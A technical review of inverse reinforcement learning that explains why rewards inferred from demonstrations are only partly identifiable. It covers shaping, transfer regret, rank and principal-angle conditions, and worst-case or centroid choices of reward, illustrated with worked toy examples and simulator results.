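# Validating reward functions learned by inverse reinforcement learning, from simple simulations to real settings

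## What inverse reinforcement learning recovers and what validation must show

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a person's or program's goal from its observed behaviour. The goal takes the form of a reward function, a rule that scores each step an agent takes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to obtain a reward function for training an artificial agent. The second aim matters most for tasks such as driving, which people can demonstrate easily but struggle to describe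 as a score.

A learned reward function should still apply outside the environment where it was learned. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) argues that even a slight change in the environment can make copied behaviour useless, while the preferences behind that behaviour still apply. This is a reason to expect learned rewards to transfer, but it does not show that any particular one does. Most tests so far have used small simulated worlds in which the experimenter wrote the true reward.

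### A small example

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which combines an environment, a reward function and a discount factor. The environment consists of the agent's possible states and actions, its starting conditions and the dynamics, which give the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

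Suppose an agent starts at a junction where three roads lead to places A, B and C, and it stays permanently at whichever place it reaches. It receives a reward of 2 for each step that ends in A, 1 for each step that ends in B, and 0 for each step that ends in C. With γ = 0.9, taking the road to A yields 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 + … = 20. The road to B yields 10 and the road to C yields 0, so the optimal policy takes the road to A.

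In IRL, the learner has the environment and a set of demonstrations but no scores. The demonstrations record the states a demonstrator passed through and the actions it took, and the learner must find a reward function that explains them. This requires a behaviour model, which is an assumption about how the demonstrator's reward produces its actions. The simplest model assumes that the demonstrator always acts optimally, though real people don't always do so.

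### Maximum-entropy IRL and behavioural cloning

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a more forgiving behaviour model that many later methods build on. The demonstrator may take any path, but better paths are exponentially more likely, and paths with equal reward are equally likely:

P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ)

Here f(path) lists how much of each feature the path contains, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, θ holds the weight of each feature in the reward, and Z(θ) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To fit θ, the algorithm compares the feature totals in the demonstrations with the totals that the current weights predict, raises the weights of features that the demonstrations contain more of, and stops when the totals match. The formula suits deterministic dynamics, and researchers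 use a refinement called maximum causal entropy when chance also affects the outcome. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the demonstrator in this refinement as maximising its return plus a bonus for randomising between actions. Under this model, departures from the best action count as random mistakes.

If a policy matches the demonstrator's feature totals and the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, the policy earns the same return as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. This holds even if the learned weights are wrong, so good performance in the original environment is not evidence that they are right.

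Behavioural cloning, the main alternative to inverse reinforcement learning, does not learn a reward. It uses supervised learning to train a policy to give the demonstrator's action in each recorded state the highest probability it can. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) calls it the most basic form of imitation learning, since it requires demonstrations but no interaction with the environment. Its supposed weakness is that an early mistake takes the agent into states the demonstrator never visited, where it makes more mistakes. In the classical analysis, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the square of the horizon (the number of steps in the task).

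This weakness of cloning is smaller than many IRL papers imply, at least in some settings. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that cloning with the logarithmic loss can escape the quadratic growth. If the demonstrator is deterministic and the learner uses one policy for all time steps, the number of demonstrations needed grows linearly with the length of the task when every step can carry reward, and stays flat when the total reward is bounded. Continuous control, where an action is a force or an angle, looks much worse. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites evidence that errors there can compound exponentially and that no change to the learning procedure alone prevents this. Cloning is therefore a serious competitor to IRL in the environment where the demonstrations were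 collected, so the distinctive case for IRL has to rest on other environments.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

A reward function that gives every step the same score makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with anything the demonstrator did but can't predict what the demonstrator will do. The maximum-entropy model rules out this reward function in the junction example, because a demonstrator with that reward would spread its trips evenly over the three roads.

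Potential shaping is harder to remove. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which no action can affect. In the junction example, let Φ be 10 at A and 0 elsewhere. Arriving at A now scores 2 + 9 = 11, and each later step at A scores 2 + 9 − 10 = 1, the same as a step at B. The return from A is still 11 + 9 = 20. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that shaping and positive rescaling preserve the optimal policy, and that any other change may fail to do so without further assumptions about the MDP.

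Shaping is harmless in every environment only if the reward depends on where a step ends. Many IRL methods learn a score for the state and action alone, so the shaping term in that score depends on the old dynamics. Suppose such a method assigns the 11 to taking the first road rather than to arriving at A, and roadworks later divert that road to C. The learned reward is then 11 for the diverted road and 10 for the road to B, so the agent takes the diverted road and ends up in the worst place. With an unshaped score of 2 for the first road, it would have gone to B. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward unidentifiable, meaning that the data also fit rewards that differ from it in ways that matter for the purpose at hand.

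Other errors cause harm however the reward is written. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three states. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the system learns a reward that ranks A first, C second and B last. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there and behaves correctly. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice. With the scores above, the learned rewards would be 2 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. The agent's loss is zero while all the roads are open and 10 once the road to A closes.

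Under the maximum-entropy model, more demonstrations could have exposed the mistake, because a noisy demonstrator sometimes takes the inferior roads, and takes the road to B more often than the road to C. With returns of 20, 10 and 0 for A, B and C, though, it takes the road to B only about once in 22,000 trips. A few hundred demonstrations would almost certainly all end at A and would fit both rankings of B and C equally well. If the returns were a tenth as large, which would make the demonstrator much noisier, about 24% of trips would end at B and 9% at C, and a hundred trips would usually settle the order. The noisier demonstrator's trips are therefore more informative, provided that its noise has the form the model assumes.

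### Three claims that need different evidence

The claim that IRL "recovered the reward" may mean any of three things. The predictive claim is that the reward can be used to predict the demonstrator's behaviour in similar conditions. The transfer claim is that an agent trained on the reward behaves well in changed conditions. The preference claim is that the reward represents what the demonstrator wants.

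Withheld demonstrations can support the predictive claim. Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. They fitted the weights of 22 road features on a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their origins and destinations. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for a model that always chose the fastest route. The predicted route matched at least 90% of the distance on 53.0% of trips, compared with 43.1% for the fastest-route model. The weights carried over from one destination to another, but the withheld trips came from the same pool of drivers, the same roads and the same twelve weeks. The results therefore don't show what the weights would predict after a bridge closed or a toll was introduced.

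Testing the claim that a learned reward transfers requires changing the environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track for a car that must drive on city streets. The new setting may differ in its dynamics, in how heavily it discounts the future, or in how random the policy is meant to be. The resulting behaviour should be judged by the true reward rather than by its resemblance to the old behaviour, since the right action may well have changed.

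Even success in new environments is not quite enough to support the preference claim. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that IRL used for imitation need not find the demonstrator's true intentions, as long as what it finds helps the imitation. IRL used to understand someone's motives does need to find them. For example, a traveller might drive to C because she wrongly believes that the road to B is closed. A reward that ranks C above B predicts her trips well until somebody corrects her, but it never described what she wanted. Conversely, a reward may describe a person's wishes accurately and still predict her actions badly if the behaviour model leaves out her habits and mistakes.

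How precise a reward needs to be therefore depends on its use. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) base their analysis on the observation that several rewards may fit equally well even with unlimited data, and that this ambiguity matters for only some later tasks.

### Taking "complexity" apart

Critics often say that IRL works in toy problems but may fail in complex ones. A problem can be complex in at least six ways, and an experimenter can vary each one separately.

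The number of states is the most obvious measure of a setting's complexity. Most IRL algorithms solve a full planning problem each time they revise the reward, and Arora and Doshi note that the state space grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. A larger space also takes more demonstrations to cover. However, a setting with many states can be simple in other ways. The Pittsburgh network had over 300,000 states, far more than a typical gridworld (a simulated board of squares), but its dynamics were deterministic and known in advance, and people had chosen its 22 features by hand.

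Dynamics can be deterministic or random, and known or unknown. An error in modeling them leads to an error in the learned reward, because the learner must explain each action by the outcome the demonstrator expected. If a driver brakes early on ice and the learner's model omits ice, the learner will infer that she prefers to drive slowly.

A reward function can be learned from hand-made features or from raw inputs such as camera images. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so only the weights have to be learned. Such a reward cannot depend on irrelevant details of the scenery, but it also cannot express a preference that the designer forgot to include. A neural network trained on camera images can express such preferences, but its reward may depend on irrelevant details. Gleave and Toyer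 report that maximum-entropy methods have scaled to gridworlds observed as pixels and to simulated continuous control, whereas Bayesian IRL, which assigns a probability to every candidate reward, had by 2022 worked only in relatively simple environments.

A long horizon hurts reward learning as well as behavioral cloning. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) derive a guarantee that holds only after the learner has gathered an amount of information that grows with the fourth power of the horizon. They call the bound conservative, and in their experiments a much shorter preliminary phase than the bound requires was enough.

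Whether the demonstrators are real or simulated may matter more than how realistic the environment is. A simulated demonstrator usually follows the behaviour model that the learner assumes, so the test can't show whether IRL would fail because that model is wrong, which is one of the main ways it could fail. Skalse and Abate note that human data differ observably from data generated under the standard assumptions. A gridworld with human players might therefore be a harder test than a detailed robot simulator with a synthetic expert.

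Finally, other agents may react to the new policy. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging into a congested motorway, where the driver already in the lane can slow down or close the gap. That driver is part of the dynamics the merging car faces, and a new policy may change how the driver behaves. Deploying the learned reward can therefore change the environment, even if nothing else does.

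### External validity and transfer regret

External validity is the extent to which a result holds for environments, people and conditions other than those studied. The six properties help specify which ones. For example, an experiment that varied only the number of states supports conclusions about larger state spaces but provides little evidence about human demonstrators or traffic that responds to the agent.

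Transfer regret puts a number on the loss in one new environment. Train one policy on the true reward there and another on the learned reward, score both by the true reward, and subtract:

transfer regret = (true return of the policy trained on the true reward) − (true return of the policy trained on the learned reward)

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if this loss is at most ε for every member of the set. Villin and colleagues likewise take the worst case over a set. Both papers include a term for the policy's randomness in the score, which makes the best policy unique and avoids the case in which good and bad behaviour are both optimal under the learned reward.

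A learned reward can pass validation on average regret but fail on worst-case regret. Suppose the road to A is closed in one environment out of a hundred. A reward that ranks C above B then has an average regret of 0.1 and a worst-case regret of 10, which is the full difference in value between B, the second-best place, and C, the worst.

The choice of test environments matters just as much. Gleave and colleagues describe an environment that moves the agent to a random state whatever it does. Every policy has the same expected return there, so regret is zero for every reward function, however bad. Low regret is therefore little evidence that a learned reward is good unless a deliberately wrong reward does worse in the same test. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) stresses that new environments also change which states an agent visits. The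 original demonstrations may contain little data on those states.

The larger difficulty is that the formula contains the true reward, which the experimenter knows in a simulation but nobody knows for a taxi driver or a doctor. Arora and Doshi therefore limit a closely related error measure to tests made during development. Outside simulation, an investigator can compare predictions with what people do after a real change in conditions, or ask people to judge what the newly trained agent does. The comparison mainly tests the predictive claim under new conditions. The judgements come closer to testing the transfer claim, but they introduce the judges' own errors.

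## When behaviour in one environment determines the reward needed in another

Even when nobody knows the true reward, one can work out which rewards are consistent with the observed behaviour and check whether the same behaviour is optimal under all of them in the new environment. If it is, it doesn't matter which of these rewards the learner picked. Whether it is depends heavily on the environment the demonstrations come from, particularly on how much the demonstrator's actions affected what happened next.

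### What a noisy demonstrator reveals

Most of the results assume the maximum causal entropy model. Let λ be the weight on the demonstrator's bonus for randomising, so that a larger λ means noisier behaviour. Let V(s) be the highest total of return and bonus that the demonstrator can expect from state s, and let Q(s,a) be the total if it first takes action a:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

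The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability of each. In this model the demonstrator takes action a with probability

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ)

With unlimited demonstrations, the learner knows π exactly. Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), so the learner can work out how much better one action is than another in the same state from how often each is taken. In the junction example with λ = 1, if a traveller takes the road to A about 22,000 times as often as the road to B, their Q-values differ by about 10, since e¹⁰ is about 22,000. Her choices don't show how much of that difference she receives on arrival and how much later.

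Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much remains unknown. Substituting the definition of Q and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The learner knows π, P, γ and λ but not V. Any function of the state can provably stand in for V, and each choice yields exactly one reward that produces the observed policy. The reward's terms in V are potential shaping with Φ = −V, averaged over the next state. The policy observed in one environment therefore determines the reward only up to potential shaping under that environment's dynamics.

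Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, the values of V. A demonstrator that always acts optimally reveals far less, because its choices show which action is best in each state but not by how much.

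### Adding a second environment

The shaping term contains the transition probabilities P, so a reward that fits a demonstrator's behaviour in one environment through shaping will usually fail to fit their behaviour under different dynamics.

In the roadworks example, the unshaped reward and the shaped one, which gives 11 for taking the first road, predict the same behaviour until the diversion. After the diversion, a traveller with the unshaped reward would almost always go to B, while one with the shaped reward would take the diverted road on about 73% of trips. Observing a dozen trips after the diversion would be enough to tell the two rewards apart.

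There is a general test for whether two environments are enough. Let |S| be the number of states, and let P⁰ and P¹ be the two sets of transition probabilities, written as matrices with one row for each pair of state and action and one column for each next state. Let E be a matrix of the same shape, with a 1 in the column of the state that the row belongs to and 0 elsewhere. If v is a list with one number per state, (E − γP⁰)v gives v(s) minus γ times the expected v at the next state, which is a shaping term. The columns of E − γP⁰ therefore generate every change to the reward that leaves behaviour in environment 0 unchanged. Now put the two matrices side by side and require

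rank[E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1

The rank is the number of linearly independent columns. It can't reach 2|S|, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves behaviour unchanged in both environments. If the rank is 2|S| − 1, the two policies determine the reward up to that constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour credit this condition to Rolland and colleagues (2022). Cao and colleagues also showed that behaviour under two different discount factors can determine the reward up to a constant.

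The leftover constant is harmless in these models because every run goes on forever, so it adds the same amount to every policy's return. It would matter in a task that the agent could end early. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite an earlier result that knowing the reward this precisely is also necessary for exact transfer to a range of dynamics in which every transition probability can vary.

### A reversed reward that fits both demonstrators

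The rank condition assumes that the learner knows both policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour constructed an example showing how badly the learned reward can perform in another environment when the learner knows these policies only approximately.

The example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also called 0 and 1. The discount factor is 0.9 and λ is 1. The true reward is 1 for each step in state 1 and 0 for each step in state 0. The learner recovers the negative of this reward, which is −1 for each step in state 1. The two training environments and the new one work as follows.

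| Environment | Where the agent goes next |
|---|---|
| Training environment P⁰ | To state 0 with probability 0.75, whatever it does |
| Training environment P¹ | To state 0 with probability 0.25, except that action 0 in state 0 raises this to 0.25 + β |
| New environment | From state 0, action 0 stays and action 1 moves to state 1; from state 1, every action stays |

In P⁰ the choice of action makes no difference, so the demonstrator picks each of the two actions half the time. It would do the same under the reversed reward, so that reward also fits its behaviour perfectly.

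When β = 0.01, one action in P¹ matters slightly. The demonstrator wants to reach state 1, so in state 0 it chooses action 0 only 49.8% of the time. A demonstrator with the reversed reward would choose it 50.2% of the time. An observer would need about 130,000 recorded choices in state 0 to identify the right reward with 95% reliability. With fewer, the reversed reward could easily fit the data as well as the true one. The condition still holds, because the rank is 3 for any β above zero, which equals 2|S| − 1 for two states.

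In the new environment, an agent trained on the true reward leaves state 0 on 79% of the steps it spends there, while one trained on the reversed reward leaves on 4%. When they start in state 0, their total returns, including the randomness bonus, are about 15.5 and 5.9. When they start in state 1, both get 16.9 because neither can leave that state. Half of all runs start in each state, so training on the reversed reward lowers the average return by about 4.81 from the best possible 16.2.

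(The paper's formula for the new environment puts the choice in state 1 instead, which would give a loss of about 1.1. Its stated loss of 4.81 follows when the choice is in state 0, so the formula is probably a misprint.)

The example works because the demonstrators had almost no influence over which state they reached. P⁰ and P¹ look very different because one usually leads to state 0 and the other to state 1, but that difference is the same for every action, and a demonstrator can express a preference only by choosing between actions. An experimenter who collected demonstrations in two such environments, confirmed that the learned reward explained both and checked the rank condition would not discover that the reward had the wrong sign.

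### Measuring how different two environments are

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of degree. For each environment, the reward changes that leave behaviour unchanged form a subspace of the space of all rewards, like a line or a plane through the origin. Principal angles describe how two such subspaces are oriented relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The next is the smallest such angle using only directions perpendicular to those already used, and so on.

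The first principal angle between two environments is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constant shift. The second, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. In the two-state example, θ₂ is about 0.4 degrees when β = 0.01 and 36 degrees when β = 0.75, the largest value allowed.

They use these angles to give two sufficient conditions for ε-transferability, that is, for a transfer regret of at most ε under all the dynamics in question. Let ε̂ be the training error. It is the largest amount by which either demonstrator would fall short of optimal if the learned reward were the true one. When the learner has demonstrations from two environments, the reward is ε-transferable to all possible dynamics on the same states and actions, with

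ε = ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2))

The constant σ sets a minimum on how much a given reward error shows up in training, and η limits how much loss that error can cause elsewhere. Both depend on the problem and on how noisy the demonstrator is.

The proof is mostly geometric. A good fit in one environment confines the learned reward to a narrow strip around the rewards that fit exactly. Two strips that cross at a wide angle overlap only in a small diamond around the true reward. If the strips are almost parallel, they overlap in a long sliver, and the reversed reward lies far along it. In the two-state example, dividing by sin²(θ₂/2) multiplies the training error by about 100,000 when β = 0.01 and by about 11 when β = 0.75.

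The other condition applies when there is only one training environment. The reward then transfers to new dynamics P with

ε = (2/η) · max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max}

Here D is the greatest distance between any two candidate rewards, and θ_max is the largest principal angle between P and the training dynamics. This angle is small whenever the transition probabilities are close, so a reward learned in one environment should still work when those probabilities change slightly. More demonstrations reduce ε̂ but do not affect the term with θ_max.

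These formulas are more useful for comparing training environments than for certifying a reward. For the usual entropy bonus, σ shrinks exponentially as the discount factor approaches 1. With two actions, γ = 0.9, rewards no larger than 1 and λ = 1, the exponential factors in the bound multiply to about 2 × 10¹², so the bound is informative only if the training error is extremely small. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that their constants tend to be large and that their conditions cover the worst case. Failing to meet these conditions is therefore not evidence that a reward won't transfer.

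Their experiment supports the direction of the effect. They simulated two demonstrators in a gridworld, one pushed north by wind and the other pushed east. The probability of a push ranged from 0.01 to 1, and each demonstrator supplied between 1,000 and a million demonstrations. They then tested the learned rewards in a world with a south wind and in a windless world where the meanings of the actions were swapped. Stronger wind increased the angle between the training environments, and the learned rewards transferred better. The demonstrators followed the assumed behaviour model exactly, so the experiment tests the geometry under favourable conditions.

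A researcher with a reasonable estimate of the dynamics can compute the angles before collecting any demonstrations, and can use them to decide which environments to collect demonstrations in. Villin and colleagues go further by letting the learner choose its own training environments.

### Why one environment cannot guarantee transfer

Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that none of three standard behaviour models can guarantee that a reward learned in one environment has the right optimal policies under arbitrary new dynamics or a new discount factor. The models are optimal behaviour, maximum causal entropy, and Boltzmann rationality, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with the return it would bring if the agent acted optimally afterwards. The result holds even with unlimited data and a correct behaviour model.

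Behaviour reveals only the average reward of an action, which becomes a problem when the dynamics change. Suppose an action leads to either of two places with equal probability, and an alternative action is worth 0.5. A reward of 1 at both places gives the first action the same average as a reward of 2 at the first place and 0 at the second, so a demonstrator would behave identically under either reward function. If the chance of reaching the first place falls to 10%, the averages become 1 and 0.2, so the first action is better than the alternative under one reward function and worse under the other.

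A shaped reward that produces the right behaviour under one discount factor can produce the wrong behaviour under another. In the junction example, where γ is 0.9, suppose the reward is shaped so that arriving at A scores 20 and each later step there scores 0. The return from A is still 20, so the agent behaves the same. If γ is 0.99 instead, the true reward makes A worth 200 and B worth 100, but under the shaped reward A is still worth 20, so the agent goes to B. Skalse and Abate point out that researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and that it can be hard to determine afterwards which one a demonstrator used.

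A new starting point, by contrast, causes no problem in their framework. But they assume that the learner knows the policy in every state and that every state is reachable. With real data, a new starting point could still take the agent to states the demonstrations barely cover.

This is compatible with the guarantees above because the two sets of results answer different questions. Skalse and Abate require exactly the same optimal policies after any change, though they expect similar dynamics to give similar policies. The guarantee for small changes tolerates some loss. The guarantee for arbitrary changes uses two demonstrators and assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. If the reward also depends on the next state, two environments reveal at most two average rewards for each action, which is too few to determine the reward when the action can lead to three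 or more states.

One option is to restrict the rewards the learner may consider. Skalse and Abate note that their negative results may not hold for a restricted class, and give the extreme case of rewards that score only a single transition. A more common restriction is to state-only rewards, which ignore the action. The shaping term normally depends on the action, because different actions lead to different next states. Adding shaping to a state-only reward therefore usually produces a reward that is not state-only, which the restriction excludes.

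Behaviour in one environment determines the reward needed in another only if the agent's choice of action makes enough difference to which states it reaches. For example, an agent on a chequerboard might have to move one square up, down, left or right at every step, so it always alternates between black and white squares. A bonus for black squares adds the same amount to every route from a given start, so demonstrations cannot show whether the bonus exists. In a new environment where the agent may also stay put, the bonus could lead it to stay on a black square forever. More generally, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant if the states cannot be assigned numbers, not all equal, such that all actions available in a state lead to the same expected number at the next step.

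Assuming that rewards depend only on the state would not have prevented the sign error in the two-state example, because the true and reversed rewards both fit that assumption. The assumption can also be wrong. A driver may care about fuel or about braking gently, and a state-only reward can't represent these preferences unless the designer adds fuel level or deceleration to the state.

### How estimation errors reach the new environment

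Even when a single reward is identifiable in theory, an algorithm has to estimate it from a limited sample. Hao and colleagues analysed how errors in that estimate carry over from the source environment, where the demonstrations come from, to the target environment, where the agent will act. They assume the two environments share states, actions and a reward, and that the learner has recorded transitions from both but no reward scores. The source data must come from an expert whose behaviour fits the maximum-entropy model (or a slight generalisation of it), but the target data may come from anyone.

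They first remove the ambiguity by assumption, fixing the average reward in each state under a chosen "anchor" policy. For example, an analyst can fix the reward for giving a patient no treatment and measure all other treatments against it. This selects one reward from the many that fit. They then analyse the error in estimating that reward, and say explicitly that their analysis does not resolve every ambiguity about which reward is right. If the anchor is wrong, perhaps because going untreated is much worse for some patients than the analyst assumed, better estimation won't correct the mistake.

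Three errors can affect the result in the target environment. The learner's estimates of the source's transition probabilities may be wrong, which distorts the reward it infers from the expert's choices. It may also solve the source equations imperfectly, leaving a residual. Finally, its estimates of the target's transition probabilities may be wrong. An error in the reward matters more when the agent gives more weight to future rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, for example, overestimating an action's reward by 0.1 inflates the value of repeating that action forever by 1.

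The obvious procedure, which Hao and colleagues call modular, estimates the reward first, freezes it and then solves the target problem. Any error left from the first stage carries directly into the target reward. Their coupled estimator solves both sets of equations at once. If the source estimate is slightly off, the source equations fail to balance by an amount that reflects the error. The joint solution uses that amount to correct the target equation, which cancels the error's effect when the error is small. Misjudged transition probabilities still cause errors in both procedures, and Hao and colleagues caution that the coupled estimator may not outperform the modular one in every finite sample, because it solves a larger problem.

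They tested this in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations. The target environment differed in its clinical dynamics, discount factor and level of randomness. In the hardest setting, the learner had 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes of 20 steps each. A third method, coupled-offset, started from the modular solution and learned a joint correction. The table gives averages over 10 datasets, with 10 training runs on each, for the least random of the three target policies.

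| Method | Regret in the target | Squared error in target state values | Squared error in the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 0.171 | 83.38 | 5.63 |
| Coupled | 0.168 | 6.74 | 4.76 |
| Coupled-offset | 0.168 | 6.42 | 18.62 |

Coupling reduced the error in state values by 92% but reduced regret by less than 2%. For the two more random target policies, it reduced regret by about 4% and 1%. These changes were in the direction the theory predicted, but the practical gain was small, at least in this simulator. All three methods are forms of IRL, so the comparison also can't show whether transferring a reward works better than copying the source expert.

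The last column of the table matters more for validation. Coupled-offset had by far the worst reward estimate but tied for the lowest regret, so ranking the methods by reward error would have put one of the two best policies last. Hao and colleagues trace its large error to poor estimates for the no-treatment action. Every other reward in a state is measured against that action, so an error there spreads to all of them.

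### Choosing a reward when several remain

Often there is no second environment and no defensible restriction on the reward, so many reward functions fit the observed behaviour. Together, these functions form the feasible set. The learner still has to act, and most IRL algorithms return an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the true reward.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead propose a worst-case approach. For transfer, they choose the policy that minimises the largest possible regret in the new environment over all rewards in the feasible set. They call this minimised worst-case regret the uninformativeness of the data for that use.

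In the junction example, suppose the learner knows only that an optimal traveller always went to A, and that rewards lie between 0 and 2 per step. The road to A then closes. B might be worth 20 and C nothing, or the other way round. An agent that commits to either place risks losing 20, while one that tosses a coin loses at most 10 on average, so the uninformativeness is 10. If the traveller also tells the learner that she prefers B to C, the agent can go to B without risk, and the uninformativeness falls to zero.

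This is one of the few quantities that bound transfer regret without requiring knowledge of the true reward. It also depends, as it should, on where the learned reward will be used. For example, the same demonstrations are perfectly informative while the road to A is open. However, the bound depends on the feasible set, and may fail if a wrong behaviour model excludes the true reward from that set.

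The bound is also hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm handles a narrower task, estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. In a second paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) acknowledge that the worst-case rule is generally hard to compute for transfer and can be too conservative. The rule's result also depends on the somewhat arbitrary limits that the analyst places on the size of the rewards.

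Their alternative in the second paper is to minimise average regret over a bounded part of the feasible set. Expected return is linear in the reward, so this is the same as training one policy on the average reward, or centroid. They derive simple formulas for it. If the demonstrator is optimal, the centroid gives 1 for the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 for the others. Under the maximum-entropy model it is just

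r(s,a) = log π(a|s)

up to a positive scale and a constant. This is the reward that Cao and colleagues' formula gives when V is zero everywhere. It is also the quantity that behavioural cloning maximises, now used as a reward for planning ahead.

The centroid is easy to estimate, and in the original environment it leads to an optimal policy. Whether it's a sensible default in other environments depends on what the demonstrator cared about. In simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the direction of every movement action in the new environment. The policies derived from the centroid repeated the demonstrator's actions as far as the new environment allowed.

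That is right for a demonstrator who cares about the actions themselves, but wrong for one who cares about the destination. In the roadworks example, log π gives about 0 for the first road, −10 for the road to B and −20 for the road to C. After the diversion, the agent takes the first road, ends up at C and loses 10. Averaging over the feasible set is a reasonable way to act when the true reward is unknown, but it adds no information about the demonstrator.

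### What the guarantees assume

These results all rest on assumptions that are hard to meet in real settings. The proofs mostly assume finitely many states and actions. Cao and colleagues say that their results largely extend to continuous settings with some technical care, but nobody can write out the matrices in the rank condition for a robot that sees through a camera. The robot would first need a compact description of its surroundings, and the guarantees would apply to that description.

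Someone also has to decide what the description includes. If it leaves out ice, as in the earlier example of the driver who brakes early, the learned reward may satisfy every condition in this theory and still fail when icy roads become more common.

The source and target must also share a state space. In the test-track example, the mathematics of Hao and colleagues requires that every situation in the city already exist as a state on the track. If no pedestrian ever appears on the track, the demonstrations provide no information about how much the driver values a pedestrian's safety, whatever the size of the principal angles. The designer has to supply features that connect the new situations to the old ones, for example by describing both pedestrians and traffic cones as obstacles. This is a substantive assumption about what the driver wants.

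Finally, the learner needs the right behaviour model, including the right discount factor and the right form of noise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that their bounds still hold, with an extra error term, when the demonstrator is slightly suboptimal. In the two-state example, though, the evidence for the correct reward was a difference between 49.8% and 50.2%, and a demonstrator's very slight habit of pressing one button would have hidden that difference.

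## When demonstrators do not behave as the model assumes

Most simulation studies favour IRL because the simulated demonstrators choose actions in the way the algorithm assumes, so it only has to work backwards from those actions to the reward. Human behaviour always departs from the assumed model to some degree.

Researchers have good reasons to simulate demonstrators. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that inferring a real person's reward from her behaviour or reports requires assumptions about her biases. If those assumptions are wrong, checking a learned reward against the inferred one repeats the error. People also have several biases at once, so an experimenter can't recruit one group that is only short-sighted and another that is only overconfident.

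### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the difficulty is one of principle. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns her reward into behaviour, including all her biases and habits. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

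1. A person's policy π is the output of her planner applied to her reward: π = p(R).
2. Watching her, for however long and in however many situations, reveals only π.
3. For every reward function, some planner turns it into π.
4. Observation alone therefore rules out no reward function.
5. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation that fits.
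6. The explanation that people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones.

They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which it cannot get from observation.

The proof of step 3 uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. For a traveller who always takes the road to A, this planner describes someone who goes there by habit, whatever she wants. Her trips also fit someone who likes A and plans well, and someone who hates A and reliably picks the worst option. A second environment can remove the ambiguity when the behaviour model is correct, but it doesn't help here, because the habit or the tendency to pick the worst option may extend to the new environment.

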